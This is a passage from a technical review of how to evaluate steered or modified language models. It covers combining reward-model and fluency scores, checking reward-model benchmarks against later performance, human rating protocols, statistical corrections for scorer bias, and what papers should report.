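A reward model offers no such separation, but a researcher can measure the overlap by scrambling the words of some good responses and seeing how far the reward falls. If the drop is large, it makes sense to use fluency only as a minimum requirement and compare the passing responses by reward. A response that doesn't pass still counts as a failure, but small differences in fluency among the others affect the result only once, through the reward.

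### Learning the weights from human ratings

All these rules fix in advance how much each quality matters. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, learn the weights from people's ratings instead. Their method draws on a bank of 48 existing metrics, including reward models, and adds new LLM judges written for the task. It puts all the scores on a common scale by subtracting each metric's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then looks for weights w, with total length 1, that maximise

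cov(Xw, y)²,

where X holds the metric scores and y the human ratings. The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its covariance with the ratings. Ordinary regression can give two nearly identical metrics large weights of opposite sign, which is a real danger with rewards and fluency scores. This method, a form of partial least squares, gives them similar weights. It then keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits the weights again.

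Performance leveled off at about 80 ratings on the three datasets that Ryan and colleagues tested. The benefit of combining metrics depended on the task. In predicting whether people approved of product descriptions, the combination reached a Kendall correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an LLM judge with the same underlying model. (Kendall's correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.) For the helpfulness of chatbot answers in HelpSteer2, it reached 0.342, barely above the judge's 0.334 and the best existing metric's 0.327. In a separate test on HelpSteer2 development data, a single metric did slightly better than five combined (0.393 against 0.387). Someone with one good reward model may therefore gain little from adding more metrics.

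A weighted sum also lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a high enough target score can make up for unreadable text. The weights depend on which outputs people rated. If nearly all of those were fluent, fluency will have had little effect on the ratings and will get a small weight, which would be badly wrong for a strongly steered model. The ratings should therefore include outputs from the systems being compared, including damaged ones. With very few ratings, some metrics will match them by chance. Ryan and colleagues recommend that someone who knows the task check which metrics the method has selected.

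A combined score can't make up for poor component scores. Mukherjee and colleagues took the geometric mean of the traditional metrics that agreed best with people on style, content and fluency, and compared it with overall human ratings.

| Overall score (Pearson correlation) | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Toxicity, English | Toxicity, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
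| Traditional metrics combined | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| Newer metrics combined | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 rating overall quality | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The traditional combination's correlation with human ratings is close to zero in three of the five columns, even though Mukherjee and colleagues picked its parts using those same ratings. Its fluency part was perplexity, which barely correlated with human judgments in this data. Perplexity can also vary far more than the other parts, so it may have dominated the geometric mean. Mukherjee and colleagues also used these ratings to pick the parts of the newer combination, so its correlations would probably be lower on new data.

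### Showing the whole trade-off

A single number at a single steering strength doesn't show how a method achieved it. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, and some of their results for Gemma-2-2B illustrate this problem. All three columns show changes from the unsteered model in scores that range from 0 to 2. Prompt steering puts a short description of the target in the prompt, and the other three methods alter activations.

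| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

HyperSteer is at least as good as S-PSR in every column, and prompt steering beats both, so no sensible weighting would change their order. A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than prompt steering but loses much more relevance. Yang and colleagues report that methods such as A-PSR beat prompt steering on the harmonic mean. But when they averaged 11 side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety, no activation method had a stronger effect than prompting without doing more damage. The rankings also differed between side effects.

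A trade-off curve makes such choices visible. The researcher runs each method at many strengths and plots the intended change against the quality that remains. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other point beats on one axis without being worse on the other. Wu and colleagues found that relevance fell steadily with strength for every method, while in earlier layers the target concept first became stronger and then weaker. Past that peak, extra strength lowers quality without strengthening the concept. These plots can be made without an LLM judge. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) plotted one for sentiment from 1,000 text openings, with a five-point sentiment classifier on one axis and the model's own likelihood on the other.

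Curves also allow comparisons at matched points, but the result depends on what is matched. Zhou and colleagues compared their adaptive schedule with constant steering. At the same confidence in the target, the adaptive schedule had better quality in 82.2% of comparisons. At the same quality, it had higher confidence in only 46.7%, which suggests the two often had similar confidence. At the same nominal strength, its quality was equal or better in 97.5%. This last figure is the least informative, because the adaptive schedule never steers harder than the constant one at any step and usually steers less.

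For a study that uses a reward model and a fluency classifier, two plots against the target score are enough, one of reward relative to the unmodified model and one of fluency. Both should include results for the unmodified model, a plain instruction in the prompt and every strength tested, including those where the text collapsed. Each point is still an average, so systems A and B would land on the same point of the fluency plot. Printing the share of responses that pass all three requirements beside each point shows the difference between them.

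## Validating the scores before relying on them

A combined score is only as reliable as the two scores behind it, however a researcher combines them. Most reward models come with some evidence of accuracy, usually a result on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with known answers. A high benchmark result is a good reason to choose one reward model over another, but it is weak evidence that the reward model can detect whether steering or unlearning has made a particular system less helpful, because the benchmark contains no text from that system. Fluency classifiers have the same problem.

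### What reward-model benchmarks predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Skywork-Llama-8B had the best average, 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on instructions with precise constraints, such as answering without the letter u.

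To see whether these scores predict anything useful, Malik and colleagues had a chat model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, which covered maths, coding, general knowledge and following instructions. They used each of 113 reward models to select one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

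The benchmark predicted training results less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same chat model with PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chat model came from different lineages, even if the benchmark score was high. A shared lineage therefore helps in training, though a model used as an evaluator should come from a different lineage than the chat model it scores.

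Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran the experiment with noisy labels that Lamparth and colleagues cite. They let each of their ten reward models serve in turn as the gold standard for the others, and measured the share of the possible improvement that a proxy achieved:

(gold reward after optimising against the proxy − gold reward before) / (gold reward after optimising against the gold model − gold reward before).

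Reward models with nearly the same accuracy often had quite different values on this measure. The kind of prompt used to measure accuracy also mattered. For best-of-n on maths prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.61 when Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.29 on chat prompts and 0.24 on coding prompts. A reward model's overall benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the prompts in a particular study.

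Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes in place of the gold model. They used each of nine reward models to pick good and bad responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of picks with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the copies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. Four copies scored slightly below the original model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

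A reward model's accuracy in matching people's choices on individual pairs was the best predictor of the votes. Its ability to rank 20 existing chat models had almost no correlation with the votes. Performance in a reward model's weakest categories also predicted the votes better than its average performance, perhaps because training can exploit any weakness. Across these nine strong reward models, scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, correlated negatively with the votes.

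Two benchmarks cover narrower tasks. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) introduced FC-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can recognise a correct tool call, meaning a structured request that a language model sends to other software. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 results, ranging from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on which model wrote the tool calls. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can identify which of two sound responses suits a particular user. Its scores had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older personalised benchmarks had even lower correlations in the same comparison, between 0.03 and 0.14.

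| Benchmark | Reward models compared | Measure of later performance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 results on seven tests | 0.87 |
| RewardBench, with noisy reward models | 10 | Gold reward after best-of-n or PPO | 0.75 or 0.61 (rank) |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations (Frick and colleagues' benchmark) | 9 | Human votes after DPO | 0.77 |
| FC-RewardBench | 11 | Best-of-32 results on tool calls | 0.84 |
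| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | An LLM judge's ratings after best-of-16 or PPO | 0.26 or 0.37 (rank) |

### Why the correlations differ

Most benchmarks measure the ability to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, and best-of-n uses almost exactly that ability. Training results also depend on other factors, such as the algorithm and the match between the two models. The tool-calling correlation is also stronger because the tasks are so similar, since both the benchmark and the later tests compare tool calls with known correct ones.

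The choice of reward models also affects the correlation. The 113 in Malik and colleagues' test had a wide range of benchmark scores, while Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong ones that would be hard to tell apart. Restricting the range in this way can lower the correlation, as it can for fluency scores. Agarwal and colleagues trained three of their 11 reward models specifically for tool calls, which probably widened the range and raised the correlation.

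Some of the differences may be due to chance. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. The 0.77 is also probably too high, because Frick and colleagues compared many measures and kept those that predicted the votes best. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.26 and 0.37 are compatible with no relationship. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are reliable because they measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs. More pairs make each accuracy estimate more precise, but they don't add reward models to the correlation.

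Better benchmarks could strengthen the link. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, recommend taking responses from many models, making many comparisons per prompt, and choosing good and bad responses that differ little except in correctness. But even an excellent benchmark would predict how well a reward model works for selecting responses or training models. A researcher who only wants to compare a steered model with its original needs to know whether the score gets that comparison right.

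### Collecting human ratings

A local validation starts with a random sample of outputs from every system and setting the paper compares, including the steering strengths at which the text breaks down. A sample from the unmodified model alone would test the scorers only on the text they are most likely to handle well. All systems should answer the same prompts, and empty or truncated outputs should stay in the sample.

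For helpfulness, raters can compare each altered response with the unmodified model's response to the same prompt, in random order and without system names. For fluency, they can rate the text before they see the prompt. Detecting a smaller difference takes more pairs. If people prefer one system 60% of the time, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance of detection requires nearly 800 pairs.

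At least two people should rate part of the sample independently, because their agreement limits how well any score can do. Suppose each pair has a better response and each rater identifies it with probability a. Two raters then agree with probability

A = a² + (1 − a)².

If two raters agree on 68% of pairs, the formula implies that each picks the better response 80% of the time. Even a perfect scorer would then match a single rater on only 80% of pairs, and the majority of three raters on 90%. A reward model that matches single raters on 70% of pairs is therefore only 10 points below the limit. These limits are approximate because the formula treats every pair as equally hard and ignores real differences in taste. If agreement is barely above chance, the researcher should improve the instructions or the choice of raters before testing any scorer.

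### Item-level and system-level agreement

Item-level agreement is how closely a score's ranking of individual outputs matches people's ranking, and system-level agreement is the same measure for whole systems. Gehrmann points out that a score can have one without the other and recommends testing whichever matches the score's intended use. Filtering individual responses requires item-level agreement, while comparing average scores requires system-level agreement.

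Item-level agreement is the easier of the two to measure. If a reward model matches the human choice on 140 of 200 pairs, its agreement is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032 and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) of about 64% to 76%. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 900 pairs. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If several come from the same prompt, the researcher should use a bootstrap, recalculating the agreement on many random resamples of whole prompts.

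A scorer can agree only modestly with people on individual items and still rank systems much as people do, because averaging cancels random errors. The reward model Athene-RM-70B matched voters on only 66.6% of individual pairs in Frick and colleagues' data, yet its ranking of the 20 chat models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Those models differed widely in quality, but versions of one model steered at different strengths will usually be harder to rank.

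Errors don't cancel if they mostly favour one system. In the invented example below, people prefer the steered response in exactly half of 200 pairs, and two scorers each match the human choice on 140 of them.

| People's choice | Scorer A: steered wins | Scorer A: unsteered wins | Scorer B: steered wins | Scorer B: unsteered wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered (100 pairs) | 70 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
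| Unsteered (100 pairs) | 30 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 140 | 60 |

Both scorers have an item-level agreement of 70%. Scorer A gives the steered model a win rate of 50%, which is correct. Scorer B gives it 70%, because 50 of its 60 errors favour the steered model.

More prompts wouldn't correct Scorer B. A measured difference between two systems has three parts:

measured difference = true difference + (average error on system 1 − average error on system 2) + chance variation.

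Adding prompts reduces only the chance variation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. Scorer B's 95% interval for the win rate is 64% to 76% with 200 prompts and 69.4% to 70.6% with 20,000. The estimate is still 20 points too high, but the narrower interval makes it look far more certain.

The researcher should therefore put the human and automatic results for each comparison side by side and count the errors in each direction. A rank correlation across systems is less useful when there are only a few. With four, a random ranking would be exactly right one time in 24.

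### Editing responses to find biases

Human ratings may show that a scorer favours one system but not why. Changing the length, hedging or register of good responses, as in the earlier bias tests, can help find the cause if raters confirm that the quality stayed the same.

The size of the bias depends on how often the feature occurs in each system's outputs. Suppose adding a hedge lowers the reward by 1.5 points, and the steered model hedges in 40% of its answers while the original does so in 10%. Hedging alone would lower the steered model's average by about

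1.5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.45 points.

If the steered model's reward trails by 0.4 points, that gap is not good evidence that its answers are worse. This calculation assumes that a hedge affects the reward equally in both models' answers, so it is better for judging whether a bias could explain a result than for correcting the average.

### Correcting for false alarms

A fluency classifier's flagged rate is also not the true share of disfluent texts. Let d be that share, s the share of disfluent texts that the classifier catches, and f its false alarm rate. The flagged rate p then includes both kinds of text:

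p = s·d + f·(1 − d), so d = (p − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of disfluent texts and flags 30% of the outputs. If its false alarm rate is 10%, the true share of disfluent outputs is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 29%. If its false alarm rate is 21%, the true share is 0.09 / 0.59, or 15%. Both false alarm rates are realistic, since Krishna and colleagues' classifier rejected human sentences at these rates in two datasets.

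This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation. Researchers have to estimate s and f from human-labelled texts, which adds uncertainty. If the researcher in the first case above estimated both from 100 disfluent and 100 fluent texts and then ran the classifier on 1,000 outputs, the 95% interval for the true share would be about 21% to 36%. Running the classifier on 100,000 outputs would narrow it only to 22% to 35%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled texts. Errors in f matter more than errors in s here, so any further labelling should focus on fluent texts.

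*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to peer reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. To get confidence intervals, the researchers resampled the papers and both error rates 10,000 times and recalculated the corrected share each time. They acknowledge that the method assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

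That assumption is especially risky when comparing systems. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of the outputs from both a steered and an unsteered model, but its false alarm rate is 21% on the steered text and 10% on the unsteered text. The true shares are then 15% and 29%. A researcher who applied one false alarm rate to both models would find no difference.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when researchers reuse a judge's error rates across systems. The correction divides by J = s − f, so any mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect when J is small. Fiedler compared two language models on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using LLM judges to mark the responses. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to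 both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. In simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected estimates less accurate than the uncorrected ones.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the systems shouldn't share a correction. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

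### Combining human labels with automatic scores

A researcher can also start from the human result and use the scorer only to make it more precise. Fiedler describes an estimator of this type, PPI++:

estimate = human average on the labelled sample + λ × (score average on all other outputs − score average on the labelled sample).

The scorer's consistent bias appears in both score averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. In the earlier example, people preferred the steered model in 50% of 200 pairs, while Scorer B gave it 70% on the same pairs. Suppose Scorer B gives it 71% on another 5,000 pairs. The best value of λ is about 0.46, so the estimate is 50% + 0.46 × (71% − 70%), or about 50.5%. The labelled pairs have to be a random sample of the same comparison, because otherwise the bias may differ between the two averages.

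How much the scores help depends on their correlation ρ with the human labels. With n labelled and N unlabelled outputs, the best λ multiplies the variance of the human average by

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N).

Scorer B's correlation with the human choices is 0.44, so the 200 labels combined with its scores are about as useful as 245 labels alone. A scorer that matched people on 90% of pairs, with equal errors in both directions, would raise that number to about 520. Scores nearly unrelated to human judgments, like those of the Russian fluency classifier (correlation 0.015), would add almost nothing. Calculating this gain before scoring thousands of outputs shows whether scoring them is worthwhile.

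The method also works with raw rewards, because λ adjusts for their arbitrary scale. If the relation between reward and human rating is curved, another estimator may be more precise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes one that first learns the average human rating at each score level, μ(score), from the labelled outputs:

estimate = average of μ(score) on the scored outputs + average of (human rating − μ(score)) on the labelled outputs.

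The second average corrects for any consistent error in the learned curve. With only a few hundred labels, the curve should be simple, because a flexible one will partly fit the noise in the ratings.

### Testing whether a scorer can replace an annotator

Accuracy and correlation don't establish how good a scorer has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rule for deciding. Their test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

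1. Set aside one annotator. For each item, measure how closely the scorer and that annotator each match the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the scorer does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the scorer. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the scorer's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of automatic scoring.
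4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The scorer passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that, on 100 items, the scorer does at least as well as one annotator on 75, and the annotator does at least as well as the scorer on 80. The annotator's share is 0.05 higher, with a standard error of 0.067. The scorer doesn't win with ε = 0.1 (p = 0.23) but does with ε = 0.2 (p = 0.014, before correction). A scorer can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than every annotator, so a paper should state ε and the two shares as well as the result.

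Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by experts. Most judges passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency. Adding four example ratings to the prompt brought two of the judges up to the pass mark on the combined ratings. Newer judges may do better.

The results on SummEval also show a weakness in the comparison itself. Mistral-7B had the lowest correlation with the experts' ratings, 0.12, but the highest average share of items on which it did at least as well as an expert, 0.62. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced labels. When most texts get nearly the same rating, a scorer can often match that rating without distinguishing good texts from bad. Fluency ratings of well-written prose are often this uniform, so the sample should include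 damaged text.

For a reward model, the simplest test uses preference pairs, because the model's scores aren't on the raters' scale. Passing shows only that the scorer agrees with raters on individual items. One-sided errors like Scorer B's could still distort a comparison between systems, so the researcher also needs to count errors separately for each system.

### What a paper should report

Researchers often skip validation. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on style transfer, the field that supplied many of today's fluency classifiers. Of these, 33 used at least one metric that nobody had validated against human ratings, 21 included no human evaluation, and only three reported statistical significance for their automatic results.

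The figure of 33 is probably too low for anyone who requires validation on the task at hand, because Ostheimer and colleagues counted a metric as validated if any study had compared it with human ratings on any style-transfer task. They also counted perplexity as validated, although studies disagree about whether it tracks fluency. Of the 45 papers that measured fluency automatically, 40 relied on perplexity. Of the 68 papers that included human evaluation, 67 left out important details, such as who the annotators were or how many rated each text.

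They ask researchers to use validated metrics, run experiments several times, test for significance, plan the size of human evaluations in advance and publish their code. For a study that relies on a reward model and a fluency classifier, a paper should report:

- The exact version of each scorer, its training data and its base model, and whether any of these overlap with the systems under comparison.
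- The chat template, the input limits, the share of outputs truncated for each system, and any clean-up of the text before scoring.
- How sentence scores became response scores, which classes counted as fluent, and the threshold, including whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the results.
- Whether either score helped to train, filter or select the outputs, or to choose the steering strength. If so, the paper needs results from an independent scorer or from people.
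- Results for every setting tested, on the same prompts, with failed outputs included.
- How many outputs people rated, how the researchers sampled them, who the raters were, what instructions they received and how often they agreed.
- Item-level agreement with a confidence interval, separately for each system. For fluency, this means the catch rate and the false alarm rate.
- The human and automatic estimates of each main difference, side by side.
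- Average length, hedging and formatting for each system, and how far the scores moved when edits changed only these features.
- Both raw and corrected scores, with intervals that include the uncertainty from the labelled sample.
- The scoring code, the human ratings and a random sample of outputs from every setting.
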